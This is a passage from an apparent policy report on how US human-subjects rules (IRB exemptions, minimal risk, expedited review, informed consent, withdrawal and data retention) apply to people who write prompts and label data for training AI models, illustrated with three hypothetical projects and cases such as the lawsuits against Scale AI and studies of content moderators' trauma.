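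The result could change if the vendor had one group of contractors write the prompts and, in a separate study, had another group only rate violent and sexual text, with random codes replacing the raters' names. Read literally, category 2 could exempt the rating study as a survey, even at 390 hours per person. An IRB could still reject the exemption by treating the raters' reading of the text as an intervention, and a university could refuse it under a welfare policy like Rochester's.

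## Is the risk minimal, and does expedited review fit?

A project with human subjects that fits no exemption can go to expedited review if the risk is minimal and all its procedures are on the 1998 list. Otherwise, it goes to the full board. Labelling projects usually fit the list, because one of its categories covers almost any task done at a keyboard. It is much harder to decide whether reading violent text, for a few minutes or for three months, is a minimal risk.

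### Whose daily life?

Under 45 CFR 46.102(j), research is minimal risk if the harm or discomfort reviewers anticipate is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or during routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* gives the example of drawing a small amount of blood from a healthy person, which is no riskier in a study than at a check-up. A comparable psychological example is a standard depression questionnaire, which may ask about suicidal thoughts. By that measure, a worker who reads one distressing reply among a hundred ordinary ones probably faces no more than minimal risk.

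The definition does not specify whose daily life it means, a problem that CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* also raises. It could be the general population's or the study participants'. The choice matters most when a lab recruits professional content moderators, who already spend their working days looking at material that most people never see.

Suppose disturbing material gives an ordinary person nightmares in 2% of weeks and a full-time moderator nightmares in 25% of weeks, and a labelling study would cause them in 20% of weeks. The study's risk would be ten times what the general population faces but lower than what moderators already face, so a reviewer who used moderators' own lives as the baseline could call it minimal. Under that baseline, moderators would get less protection because their jobs had already harmed them.

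The second reading also becomes circular when a project is long. Once a contractor has spent a month reading violent text for 30 hours a week, such text is part of their daily life. A study could then pass a test it would have failed on their first day.

SACHRP, the HHS advisory committee, preferred the first reading. In seven cases published by HHS to supplement recommendations from March 2007, a subcommittee used a fixed threshold, the daily life of "the average person". In one case, researchers want to run focus groups about relief aid in South Asian villages devastated by a tsunami and civil unrest. The villagers already live with hunger, illness and violence, but this does not raise the level of risk that counts as minimal. The same reasoning would apply to crowdworkers in dangerous or very poor places.

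Some universities have chosen a standard themselves. The University of Washington's *minimal risk* page describes the university's standard as "absolute", and its reviewers consider psychological, social, economic and legal risks as well as physical ones. The regulation's wording allows either reading, but the absolute standard is better. A relative standard lets researchers take greater risks with people whose lives are already harder, which is difficult to reconcile with the Belmont principle of justice.

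### Does experience protect people?

A moderator's experience can still matter under a fixed threshold, but only if it changes how much the study would hurt that person. Two of the subcommittee's cases show the difference. In the first, researchers interview people about end-of-life decisions. The interview is above minimal risk for newly bereaved relatives, but may be below it for terminally ill patients in a support group, who have thought about the subject for a long time and find it less distressing. In the second, leukaemia patients have three bone marrow biopsies in five days. They have all had biopsies before, but the study is still above minimal risk because that experience doesn't reduce the pain or the chance of infection.

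Professional moderators could resemble either group. Familiarity may make a single violent passage less shocking, as it does for the support group. But if the harm builds up with repeated exposure, a moderator with three years' experience may be closer to breaking down than a beginner. A lab that argues its workers' experience lowers the risk should therefore have evidence that experienced workers suffer less from this kind of task, not just a CV showing that they have done it before.

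In another of the subcommittee's cases, a hard exercise test might be minimal risk for young athletes but not for people over 65 with risk factors for heart disease. Because the study includes both groups, the whole study is above minimal risk. Similarly, a labelling project that recruits the general public will probably include some people who have survived the kind of violence they are reading about. An IRB cannot dismiss the risk to them just because most workers would be fine.

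### The suit against Scale AI

The clearest account of what can go wrong in AI training work comes from a lawsuit. Morgante reported in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit* (2025) that contract workers filed a class action against Scale AI, Smart Ecosystem and Outlier AI in federal court in California on January 17, 2025. Scale AI supplies much of the labelled data behind leading models and recruits workers through platforms such as Outlier. The workers accuse the companies of negligence and of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law.

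Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, summarises the complaint in *Schuster v. Scale AI*. The workers allege that their tasks involved suicidal thoughts, child sexual assault and other violence, and that they received too little warning or support. Some describe hours-long conversations that demanded their full attention because the AI kept asking follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios. They attribute post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety to the work.

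The complaint also alleges "moral injury", meaning the emotional and behavioural problems that can follow when people act against their deeply held values. Reviewers who consider only what workers will read can easily miss this harm, because someone who has to write as an abuser to test a chatbot may feel worse about what they wrote than about the chatbot's reply.

Shmueli and colleagues considered harm less likely in writing tasks than in labelling or evaluation, where workers may have to judge offensive material repeatedly. Their example of a writing task was composing a story from a set of pictures, some of which might upset the writer. Their ranking makes sense for that task, but it should not reassure a reviewer about jobs that require workers to invent offensive material.

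The allegations do not prove that the work caused the injuries or show how common such injuries are among Scale's workers. The company disputed the claims. The case was still pending when Epstein Becker Green described it in 2025, and its current status is unclear.

A separate wage case has gone further. A California court has given preliminary approval to a settlement with people who worked for Scale, Smart Ecosystem or the staffing firm HireArt while living in the state between December 2020 and February 2026, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. The workers argued that Scale treated them as independent contractors when they were legally employees. Scale denied liability. The settlement concerns pay and working conditions such as breaks, so it is not evidence about psychological injury, but it does bear on who is responsible for the workers' safety. Gazetteer SF reported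 that the US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation into Scale in May 2025.

### Exposure for minutes and for months

Most other evidence of serious harm also comes from people who did the work for a long time. In reports filed with a Kenyan court in December 2024, a doctor diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 Facebook content moderators, who had typically worked shifts of eight to ten hours. All of them were suing Facebook's parent company, and people who have been badly hurt are more likely to sue, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how common PTSD is among moderators in general. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a similar suit. The settlement showed that the company took the claims seriously, but it did not measure harm either.

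A 2024 survey of content moderators by Ruth Spence and colleagues bears more directly on how much exposure is safe. Moderators who saw distressing content more often reported more psychological distress and more secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from exposure to what happened to someone else). The researchers surveyed moderators only once, so they could not establish that exposure caused the distress. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if more exposure does more harm, which gives reviewers a reason to ask how long workers will be exposed as well as what they will see.

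Long exposure to text and speech can distress annotators even without the graphic images that social media moderators see. Shmueli and colleagues cite a 2000 report by the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data for researchers. Its annotators of broadcast news had felt intensely irritated and overwhelmed and had nightmares about the task, and the consortium arranged activities to relieve their stress. The report does not show how many people had these reactions, but it suggests that long, repetitive annotation can be a strain even when the material is not extreme.

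The evidence on short tasks is more encouraging. In 2022 Anthropic described an experiment in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to draw harmful replies from its models. At each turn, a worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, so the task combined prompt writing with preference labelling. Some of the workers answered a short survey about their feelings, which were on average more positive than negative. But workers could choose their own topics and stop when they liked, so people who disliked the task probably did less of it or left. A survey straight after a task also cannot detect problems that appear weeks later.

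More recent work treats this kind of testing as a distinct occupational risk. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), by Sachin Pendse and colleagues, compares people who probe models for harmful behaviour with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. The comparison with actors is the most useful, because actors also have to adopt a character and then leave it behind. The paper uses these parallels to propose protections for testers, but it does not estimate how many become ill.

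Another possible risk is that rewards in game-like tasks could encourage addictive behaviour, a concern Shmueli and colleagues cite. They also note that Mechanical Turk lets workers set daily targets for tasks and earnings. Paying a bonus for every successful attack on a chatbot, or ranking workers on a leaderboard, could keep people at an upsetting task after they would otherwise have stopped. This effect is plausible but has not been measured, and it is easy to avoid.

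None of this evidence comes from ordinary preference labelling, in which a worker might compare two recipes or two summaries of a news story. Moderators see far worse material, and Anthropic's workers were trying to produce it. For an ordinary project, a reviewer has to judge the risk from the content and the hours worked. A few hours of harmless comparisons resemble things most people do online. Six months of full-time comparisons might not be as harmless, because boredom, time pressure and fear of having work rejected could do harm even without violent text.

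### How expedited review works

Expedited review uses fewer reviewers than full-board review but applies the same standards for approval. The lab must minimise the risks as well as meet the requirements on consent, risks and benefits, and fair selection. Where appropriate, it must also protect privacy, add safeguards for vulnerable people and monitor the data to keep subjects safe.

The last of these requirements could help labellers a good deal. If the lab asks workers about their sleep each week, the reviewer can require someone to read the answers and act on them.

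Under the 2018 version of the rule, reviewers presume that research on the list is minimal risk, and a reviewer who disagrees must record the reason. The 1998 list, which HHS still publishes, warns against that assumption. The two texts can be reconciled, because the reviewer must still assess every project. But only a reviewer who finds more than minimal risk has to do the extra paperwork, so a busy reviewer with no evidence about labelling may leave the presumption in place.

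In 2017 recommendations that HHS publishes, SACHRP advised reviewers to consider the subjects' age, health, social and economic circumstances, and experience in relation to the likely harms, along with any steps the researchers were taking to reduce risk. A lab can therefore propose safeguards first and have the reviewer judge the project with them in place.

HHS explains that research eligible for expedited review no longer needs yearly review after approval unless the IRB decides otherwise and records why. Before the 2018 changes, an IRB had to review continuing research at least once a year. Michigan State University's copy of the rule also ends this requirement for any study that has reached data analysis.

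Losing the annual review matters less for labelling than it might seem, because a 13-week project would have finished nine months before its first annual review. An IRB worried about nightmares or exhaustion needs a report after the first two weeks, which it can still require as a condition of approval. The lab must also report unanticipated problems promptly, as in any non-exempt study, and get approval before changing the work, for instance by adding a new category of violent prompt.

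### Does labelling fit the 1998 list?

Category 7 is the natural place for human feedback. It has two parts:

- research on individual or group characteristics or behaviour, including perception, cognition, language, communication and cultural beliefs;
- research that uses surveys, interviews, oral history, focus groups, programme evaluation, "human factors evaluation" or "quality assurance methodologies".

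The first part covers studies of why raters disagree, or of how people from different backgrounds judge the same reply. The second covers preference labelling that works like a survey. The other methods in the second part are useful when the task doesn't resemble a survey. Human factors evaluation studies how people work with a system, such as whether users notice a chatbot's mistakes. Quality assurance checks whether a product meets a standard, which can include looking for faults in a chatbot by trying to make it produce forbidden replies.

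The list defines none of these terms. Its drafters in 1998 could not have had chatbots in mind, and a strict reviewer might limit "quality assurance" to things like audits of hospital care. Even so, category 7 solves a problem with the exemptions. Writing prompts to defeat a chatbot's safeguards is hard to describe as a survey, but fairly easy to describe as behaviour involving language, or as a quality check. The category also has no limit on length and, unlike exempt category 3, does not require an intervention to be harmless and inoffensive.

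A project can combine several categories. Category 6 covers data from "voice, video, digital, or image recordings made for research purposes". It would apply to a lab that records spoken conversations with a voice assistant or films people's faces as they read replies. "Digital" might also cover a saved text chat, but category 7 is the safer choice because the other recordings listed in category 6 are of sounds and images.

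Recordings made only to supervise workers do not clearly fit category 6. King & Siegel report that the complaint in the wage case against Scale alleged that monitoring software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers. Such screenshots are management records if a vendor uses them only to check hours, but they become research recordings if a lab studies them to learn how people make decisions. In that case, the IRB should know about them before the work begins.

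A project that uses a heart-rate sensor would lose its exemption under exempt category 3 but may still qualify for expedited review. Expedited category 4 includes physical sensors on the surface of the body, provided that the procedure is routine in clinical practice and that regulators have cleared any medical device for marketing. A single reviewer could therefore review a study that measures raters' stress.

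One privacy condition applies to every category on the expedited review list. It covers much the same harms from disclosure as exempt category 2, plus stigma and loss of insurance, but a lab can meet it with protections that reduce the privacy risks to a minimal level. The list also excludes classified research, however harmless. If an intelligence agency's classified study of how analysts rate its chatbot needed IRB review at all, the study would have to go to the full board.

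Some of SACHRP's 2017 proposals would have described labelling more clearly. One new category would have covered surveys that are not exempt, computer-based tasks in which people report on themselves, and non-invasive behavioural tasks. Another would have covered benign interventions that are too long to be exempt. A harmless rating study that ran for several weeks would clearly have fit the list, and no one would have had to decide what "human factors evaluation" means.

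The same document describes some surveys as ineligible for exempt category 2 "because there are risks to subjects other than informational risks". SACHRP seems to have assumed that a distressing survey would go to expedited review. But category 2 has no condition that excludes surveys with other kinds of risk, so a reviewer who wants to send a survey about torture to expedited review has some support in the committee's assumption and very little in the regulation.

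### The review due every eight years

The 2018 rule requires the HHS secretary to evaluate the expedited list at least every eight years, and to amend it as appropriate after consulting other agencies and inviting public comment. The first evaluation was due by July 19, 2026 if the eight years run from July 19, 2018, when the revised rule took effect. It is due in January 2027 if they run from the general compliance date of January 21, 2019.

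HHS does not seem to have published a revised list. According to its guidance on the 2018 rule, last reviewed in January 2019, the first revision "has not occurred yet". The department may still have met its deadline, because it only has to evaluate the list and could decide to leave it unchanged. But reviewers are still using a list from 1998 for work that barely existed then.

A new list would be most useful for labelling if it gave examples of when disturbing content poses more than minimal risk. Without such examples, adding more kinds of online task would extend the presumption of safety to work that HHS has never assessed.

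### Protecting people who read disturbing text

Epstein Becker Green recommends that employers tell workers what kind of material to expect, let them opt out of disturbing content, train them to deal with it, provide mental health care and investigate complaints. These steps are sensible, but they are a law firm's advice on avoiding liability, and the firm cites no trials showing how much they reduce injury. An opt-out can prevent exposure, while counselling mostly helps workers who are already distressed.

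An opt-out works only if contractors aren't penalized for using it. Contractors who lose hours whenever they skip a violent task have a strong reason to do it anyway, especially if they need the income. The vendor should offer other work at the same rate and should not count skipped tasks against a worker's accuracy score. It should also avoid bonuses for finding the most extreme replies, at least for people who have already spent a long time on the task.

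The most reliable protection is to reduce how much disturbing material anyone reads. A lab can remove duplicates, use software to sort the obvious cases, shorten long passages and stop collecting labels when more of them would do little to improve the model. The Belmont Report says researchers should consider whether they need human subjects at all. That applies well here, because if a model can write many of the hostile prompts, people may need to check only a sample.

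Spreading the work among more people is less straightforward, because it reduces each person's exposure but not the total. Suppose Project C limited each contractor to 30 minutes of harmful material a day, five days a week, with harmless tasks for the rest of the time. Over 13 weeks, each person's exposure would fall from 390 hours to 32.5. But if the client still wanted 117,000 hours of this work, the project would need 3,600 people instead of 300.

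This arrangement would reduce the total harm only if harm grows faster than hours of exposure, so that twelve people with 32.5 hours each suffer less in total than one person with 390. That is plausible, since people can recover between short sessions. But the minimal-risk test applies to the risk to each subject, so a lab could pass it by exposing many more people without reducing the total harm. An IRB should ask for the total hours as well as the daily limit.

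Monitoring can catch problems early, but it creates a privacy risk. In the HHS case about a workplace survey, lower-ranking and non-permanent workers face a greater risk of retaliation if their supervisors see critical answers. A contractor who reports nightmares might similarly fear losing the contract. The lab should have someone outside the vendor's management collect these reports, keep them separate from performance records and give the vendor only group totals. That person also needs the authority to stop the work if the reports show harm.

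Trained staff and breaks can also lower the risk. In one of the HHS cases, a psychologist interviews outpatients with schizophrenia for three hours, in one-hour sessions with breaks. The subcommittee considers the study minimal risk, partly because a trained interviewer reduces the distress. A labelling platform usually has no interviewer. The closest equivalent would be a supervisor who knows the signs of trauma and speaks to each worker regularly. This would be feasible for 300 contractors but expensive for thousands of anonymous crowdworkers.

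### The three projects at the fifth step

Project A should qualify for expedited review if it is not exempt. It might not be exempt if the IRB insists on exempt category 3 and the workers spread their 2.5 hours over several days. Expedited category 7 covers the comparisons, and the risk is minimal if the lab has filtered out violent and sexual requests.

Imperfect filtering would probably be acceptable. If 1% of the pairs were disturbing and the lab assigned them at random, each worker would see one on average, and about 63% of workers would see at least one. Reading one unpleasant exchange in an afternoon is an ordinary experience for people who use the internet. The lab should still let workers skip a pair without penalty, because a few pairs could be much worse.

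Project B's main risk is to privacy. Reading replies about abortion or immigration for an hour is no more upsetting than much of the news, so the content should not take the project beyond minimal risk. If the lab uses broader demographic groups or restricts access to the file, one reviewer should be able to approve the project under category 7. If the lab publishes records detailed enough that people could be identified, the project should go to the full board.

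In one of the HHS cases, researchers test the memory of people who use cocaine. These subjects could lose their jobs or be prosecuted if the data were disclosed, so the study initially poses more than minimal risk. Stronger confidentiality, including restricted access to the data, would probably reduce the risk to minimal. Project B can strengthen confidentiality in the same way without changing what participants do.

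If Project C were federally funded research with human subjects, category 7 would probably cover both the prompt writing and the rating, so the project would start with a presumption of minimal risk even though each contractor would work 390 hours. The reviewer should reject that presumption because few people spend 30 hours a week inventing abuse and reading violent text, and the evidence from moderators gives good reason to expect that some contractors would suffer lasting harm.

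The full board could still approve Project C. Research above minimal risk is lawful if the lab reduces the risks as far as it can and the likely benefits justify the remaining risk. The board could require a short pilot with a few contractors, weekly health checks and a halt to the work if several people develop symptoms. It could also consult a trauma psychologist, since the rule allows an IRB to invite outside experts.

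The client would have to change the job itself to bring the project down to minimal risk, because adding warnings and counselling to the original 390 hours would make it safer but not minimal risk. Each contractor might do a few short sessions with milder material, choose which topics to avoid and spend most of the week on ordinary comparisons. The lab would also need evidence from the pilot that distress stayed close to what the general population experiences in daily life.

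## What must workers be told, and can they withdraw?

How much a lab must tell its workers depends on the project's classification under the Common Rule. Most labelling projects fall into categories with few or no consent duties.

| Classification | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Outside the rule, not research, or no human subjects | Nothing |
| Exempt category 2 (surveys) | No consent, though the university may ask for a notice |
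| Exempt category 3 (benign interventions) | Agreement beforehand to the intervention and data collection, and to any deception |
| Expedited or full-board review | Informed consent under 45 CFR 46.116, normally with a signed form, unless the IRB waives or alters it |

These duties do not depend on how risky the work is. A worker in an exempt survey could rate descriptions of torture for a month with no federal right to know beforehand what the job involved. A worker who compared recipes for an afternoon while wearing a heart-rate sensor would have a right to a full explanation, because the sensor moves the study to expedited review.

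### What informed consent has to cover

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires investigators to get consent before involving anyone in a study, use language people understand, give them enough opportunity to consider taking part, and minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. The consent form must open with a short account of the points most likely to help someone decide, and must include whatever "a reasonable person would want to have" to make an informed decision.

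The regulation then lists what to tell each person. The most relevant items for labelling are:

- that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will take and what people will do;
- any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts;
- how far the lab will keep identifying records confidential;
- for research above minimal risk, whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries;
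- whom to contact with questions or after an injury;
- that people may refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty or loss of benefits they would otherwise have.

A task description on a platform usually covers little beyond the procedure. "Choose the better reply," for example, leaves out what the lab will do with the choice. A description may also give the time per task when the worker needs the total. Project C's contractors would spend 390 hours on tasks that sound trivial at two minutes each.

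The confidentiality statement should cover any monitoring as well as the ratings. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reports an accusation that Scale AI spied on people who train AI. Whether or not that is true, workers can't judge a promise to keep their ratings confidential unless they know whether software is also recording their screens. If the lab collects identifiable information, the form must also include a statement on its future use.

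Some further items apply only "when appropriate", and two of them suit labelling well. A lab can explain when it would drop a worker without the worker's agreement, for instance after several failed attention checks. It can also promise to tell workers about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue, such as if a quarter of raters reported nightmares in the first two weeks.

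### Profit and the client's name

One of these further items requires researchers, where appropriate, to tell people that someone may profit from their biospecimens, such as blood or saliva, and whether they will get a share. The regulation has no matching item for information, so a company that builds a paid chatbot from workers' ratings does not have to mention profit. The difference probably reflects old disputes over human tissue, such as the one over Henrietta Lacks, whose cancer cells became the basis of commercial products without her knowledge.

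No item on the list requires the lab to name its funder or client either. The best argument for naming the client is the general condition that workers be told what a reasonable person would want to know. Some evidence suggests that workers care what their work is for. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, presents a survey of 160 US data workers, in which 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 54% were concerned about surveillance. A person with those concerns might well accept work for a hospital and refuse it for a police contractor. An IRB could reasonably require the client's name on this basis, but this is a judgment on which IRBs could differ.

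### The ban on waiving rights

Informed consent may not include language that makes people waive their legal rights or appear to waive them, or that releases the investigator, sponsor or institution from liability for negligence. A consent form for Project C could not make contractors give up the right to sue if careless management left them traumatised.

The ban covers the consent but not every other document a worker accepts. A vendor could put a liability waiver in its terms of service, have workers click through the terms when they join, and show them a consent form with no waiver a week later. The regulation might not reach the earlier document if read literally, but a sensible reading should include it because the worker has to accept both to take part. An IRB that reviews a project with a vendor should ask for the vendor's contract and any non-disclosure agreement along with the consent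 form.

### When an IRB can waive consent

An IRB may waive consent, or let a lab leave out or change some of the listed items, if it finds that:

- the research carries no more than minimal risk;
- the lab could not practicably do the research without the waiver or change;
- if the research uses identifiable information, the lab could not practicably use it in any other form;
- the waiver or change will not harm people's rights and welfare;
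- the lab will give people further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

A labelling lab can seldom show that consent is impracticable, because it already communicates with every worker through a screen and can put a notice on the first page. It has a better case for changing one item of the consent information. For example, if workers are comparing a client's chatbot with a rival's and knowing the client would bias their choices, the lab could ask the IRB to let it withhold the client's name until the end. An IRB should not accept a wish to keep a product secret from competitors as proof that disclosure is impracticable, because that is a business reason.

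If the IRB only alters the consent, it must keep the general conditions, including the ban on waiving rights. It may also let a lab ask people screening questions before they consent, which would help Project B recruit people from different backgrounds.

The IRB can separately waive the signed form under section 46.117(c), and most online studies with minimal risk should qualify. One ground is that the research involves nothing for which people normally give written consent outside research. The contracts people sign before labeling data for a living set the terms of a job and are not consent to reading a chatbot's replies. Another ground is that the form would be the only record linking a person to the study, and the main risk is a breach of confidentiality. That could fit Project B, where signed forms would show who had answered questions about religion and abortion. If the IRB waives the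 form on that ground, the lab must ask each person whether they want a signed record.

### What paid workers learn about the job

Labelling contracts are usually secret, but a few have been disclosed. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), five workers in Kenya and Nigeria used European data protection law to request their records from two outsourcing companies, Sama and Teleperformance. Four received a contract or appointment letter. Two, both Sama workers, also received their non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which the company had not given them when it hired them. Under the Common Rule, anyone who signs a consent form must get a written copy.

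One Teleperformance worker was told when hired that the job was only to translate text from a local language, but it turned out to be content moderation and training new staff. A document describing another worker's duties at Sama referred to helping "our community" and never used the words "content moderation". It also did not mention traumatic material or psychological risk. Either omission would be a clear failure of informed consent in a study that required it.

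The NDAs covered information about employees and the company's operations. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that this could stop workers from discussing their own hours, tasks and performance standards. The obligations lasted five years after the job ended, and the company could seek court orders against workers who broke the NDAs. One worker's first copy lacked the page with clauses 4 to 11, which included the five-year term and the provision for court orders.

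Two NDAs from one company can't show what is normal in the industry, and these workers were content moderators. But the wording is reliable because the documents came from the company itself. The US survey suggests that data workers there face a similar problem, since Communications Workers of America calls for them to be able to organise without fear of breaking restrictive NDAs. US labour law protects most employees who discuss their pay and conditions with each other, but generally not independent contractors.

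Some secrecy is justified. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what each user wants, and rate and criticise several possible replies. They don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests, including where the person may live. OpenAI filters out personal details first but acknowledges that some get through. A contractor who reads a stranger's account of a divorce should have to keep it confidential. An agreement limited to users' information and unreleased products would require that and still let the contractor tell a doctor, a union or an IRB what the work is like.

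Code names are weaker evidence of secrecy towards workers, because freelancers on a project with a code name may still know the client. According to Digital Today, Business Insider found that about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at the labelling company Handshake AI were working on "Project Stagecraft", writing realistic work requests to train ChatGPT. If nobody tells freelancers who the client is, though, the structure of the industry makes it hard to guess. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* describes a study in which Amazon had 18 suppliers of data work. One of them, Appen, worked for every large technology company in the study except Google.

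### Pay as pressure and pay as wages

The Belmont Report warns against coercion, which is a threat of harm to make someone comply, and undue influence, which is an excessive or improper reward offered for the same purpose. A labelling vendor that stops giving work to people who decline violent content is coercing them. Paying triple for that content may be undue influence, because someone with rent due may find the offer hard to refuse.

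Many data workers are short of money. In the US survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About a quarter of the workers spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of all respondents were paid for waiting. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would average $11.76 an hour. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so these figures could overstate hardship among data workers overall.

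Rates are lower still for some workers abroad. AFP (2025) interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents a task. At Project A's pace of 40 comparisons an hour, that would be $2 to $10 an hour.

An IRB used to medical volunteers might keep payments small so that nobody takes part only for the money. Shmueli and colleagues quote University of Virginia guidance that payment "should not constitute undue inducement to participate". For labelling, low pay would be a bad way to meet this standard, because workers with other options would leave, while the most vulnerable, who depend on the platform, would stay and earn less.

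High pay is also less suspicious when it is the market price of a skill. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms that recruit coders, lawyers and bankers to train models for up to $150 an hour. A lawyer who can earn that elsewhere is under no special pressure to accept. High pay also can't tempt anyone into danger if the task is harmless. Undue influence is a serious worry only when the work carries a risk that people would refuse if they could afford to, as in Project C. In such cases, it is better to reduce the risk and offer other work at the same rate.

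Vendors may have little freedom to offer this. Tech Policy Press cites one data-work company that got 48% of its profits from a single technology client. It also reports that Google ended its contract with Appen after US workers demanded a raise from $10 to $14 an hour. The demand may not have caused the decision, but workers elsewhere could easily conclude that it did.

### Stopping work

OHRP's 2010 guidance on withdrawal covers non-exempt research that HHS conducts or supports. When someone withdraws completely, the investigator must stop interacting with them to collect data and stop obtaining identifiable private information about them from any source. One of the guidance's examples is showing people images on a computer monitor and measuring their response times, which is similar to labelling. People can also withdraw from only part of a study. Someone in Project B might complete the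 questionnaire, stop rating, and agree to a follow-up interview.

Workers on a crowdwork platform can face a penalty for stopping even if the lab imposes none. Older versions of Mechanical Turk's developer tools let customers screen workers by the share of accepted tasks they had returned or let expire. The regulation requires a statement that stopping will bring no penalty, and does not limit this to penalties from the investigator. A lab that knows the platform counts unfinished tasks against workers can't honestly make that statement without addressing that penalty.

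The size of each task affects what workers are paid if they stop early. If Project A posts its 100 comparisons as a single task and a worker stops after 60, the platform normally pays nothing. If it posts each comparison separately, the worker has earned 60% of the money. A single task makes it easier to finish in one day, as a strict reading of exempt category 3 requires, but the lab would then need another way to pay people who stop halfway, such as a bonus. A sensible model is the Food and Drug Administration's advice for medical studies that payment should build up as a study progresses and not depend on finishing.

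### Keeping the data

The right to stop does not include a right to take back one's data. OHRP interprets the regulations as letting investigators keep and analyse what they have already collected, even if it identifies the person, as long as the analysis is within the plan the IRB approved. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, adds that investigators don't need the person's consent for this. Investigators may agree to delete the data if someone asks, after consulting the funding agency. OHRP recommends telling people in advance whether investigators will keep or delete their data if they withdraw.

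The guidance is about analysing data and predates the use of preference labels to train chatbots. A lab whose approved plan describes the training can probably keep using the labels of a worker who has withdrawn. If the plan mentions only a comparison of two chatbots, the lab should go back to the IRB before it trains any model.

### Why labels are hard to remove from a trained model

A lab can easily delete a label from a file as long as it can still tell whose label it is. Removing the label's effect from a trained model is harder. In the earlier example, 100 workers compare the same two replies and 73 choose A, so the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(73/27), or 0.995. If one of the 73 withdraws, the gap becomes ln(72/27), or 0.981, and the predicted share for A falls from 73% to 72.7%. The lab could correct the number directly in this case because there is only one pair of replies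 and nothing else to learn.

A real reward model calculates all its scores from the same large set of internal values, rather than storing a separate number for each pair, and every label changes many of those values slightly. Each change also depends on the changes before it, so subtracting a worker's changes at the end would not produce the model the lab would have had without that worker. The main model then learns from millions of the reward model's scores, so the lab would have to retrain both models to remove the worker's labels exactly.

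Researchers have found ways to reduce the computation this takes. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. If a lab used ten equal parts and kept each worker's labels together, one withdrawal would mean retraining on only a tenth of the data. But each model learns from less data, which can make it less accurate, and the main model would still need retraining. Approximate methods adjust a finished model directly, but leave some uncertainty about how much the withdrawn data still influences it.

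A lab could reasonably refuse to remove a worker's ordinary ratings. One worker in Project A supplies 0.5% of the labels, and nobody could recover that person's opinions from the finished chatbot. The case for removal is stronger when workers write text, because a model can memorise an unusual passage and repeat it. It is also stronger when the lab fits separate preference weights for each person. Those weights are easy to delete, but the features the model learned partly from that person's choices would remain.

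The best arrangement is to let workers withdraw their labels until a set deadline before training starts. This conflicts slightly with anonymity, since a lab that has destroyed every link between workers and labels can't find a worker's labels to delete them. The lab can solve this by storing a random withdrawal code with each worker's labels and showing it only to that worker, who can later send the code without giving a name.

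### A notice for Project B

The notice below assumes that the questionnaire takes ten minutes and that the lab uses broad demographic groups so that it can publish the file. If Project B is exempt under category 2, the Common Rule does not require a notice. This notice would also cover the main points of informed consent if an IRB sent the project to expedited review.

> This is a voluntary university research study of how people with different backgrounds and values judge a chatbot's replies. You will answer questions about your background and values for about 10 minutes, then rate replies for about an hour. The topics include abortion, religion and immigration, and some replies may offend you. You can skip anything. You will probably not benefit directly, but the results may help people build better chatbots. We will pay you $21, or $18 an hour. If you stop early, we will pay for the time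 you have spent and will not reject your work. We will not store your name or platform ID with your answers. We will publish the answers under random codes, with broad groups for details such as age and region, but someone who knows you took part might still recognise your record. Anyone, including a company, may use the file for other research or to train AI without asking you again. They may make money from it, and you will not receive a share. At the end, you will see a withdrawal code. If you send it to us within 30 days, we will delete your answers. After that we will publish the file, and we cannot recall copies or remove your answers from models that other people train. You can email the lab with questions or problems, or call the university's IRB about your rights. Both contacts are on the next screen, and you can save a copy of this page.

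The sentences about profit and deletion go beyond what the rule requires and cost the lab almost nothing. The promise to pay people who stop early costs more. Some people will probably rate carelessly for five minutes and leave with $1.50, but even if 100 did, the lab would lose only $150.

A much shorter notice could be enough for Project A. It would state that the project is research, that the labels will train a model, and that workers can stop and still get paid for what they have finished.

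### What Project C's contractors would lack

Project C's contractors have no federal right to such notice, because the Common Rule does not cover their work. The vendor could still tell them about the hours, the violent and sexual text, the pay and the monitoring. It could not say who will use their prompts, or for what product, without naming the client.

If Project C were federally funded research with human subjects, the vendor would have to disclose much more to workers, including the foreseeable psychological harm, such as trauma symptoms that may outlast the job, and whether it would provide treatment or compensation. The IRB could not waive or shorten these disclosures if it found more than minimal risk. An NDA like Sama's would also need to change so that contractors could report an injury or discuss the work with a therapist.

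Even with full consent, contractors would lose income by withdrawing. At $15 an hour, one who stopped after three weeks would give up $4,500 over the remaining ten, and a promise of no penalty does not cover wages for work not done. The client would keep the prompts from the first three weeks. To have them deleted, the contractor would have to ask the vendor to pass on the request, without knowing which company held them.

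## What happens when the data is reused for a purpose unknown at collection?

A dataset of human feedback can stay in use for years after the project that paid for it has ended. Anyone with a copy can train a different model on it, combine it with other data or use it to study the people who produced it. The workers seldom hear about these later uses. The Common Rule imposes fewer requirements on people who reuse data than on those who collect it, and usually none once the identifiers are removed.

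### After a lab removes the identifiers

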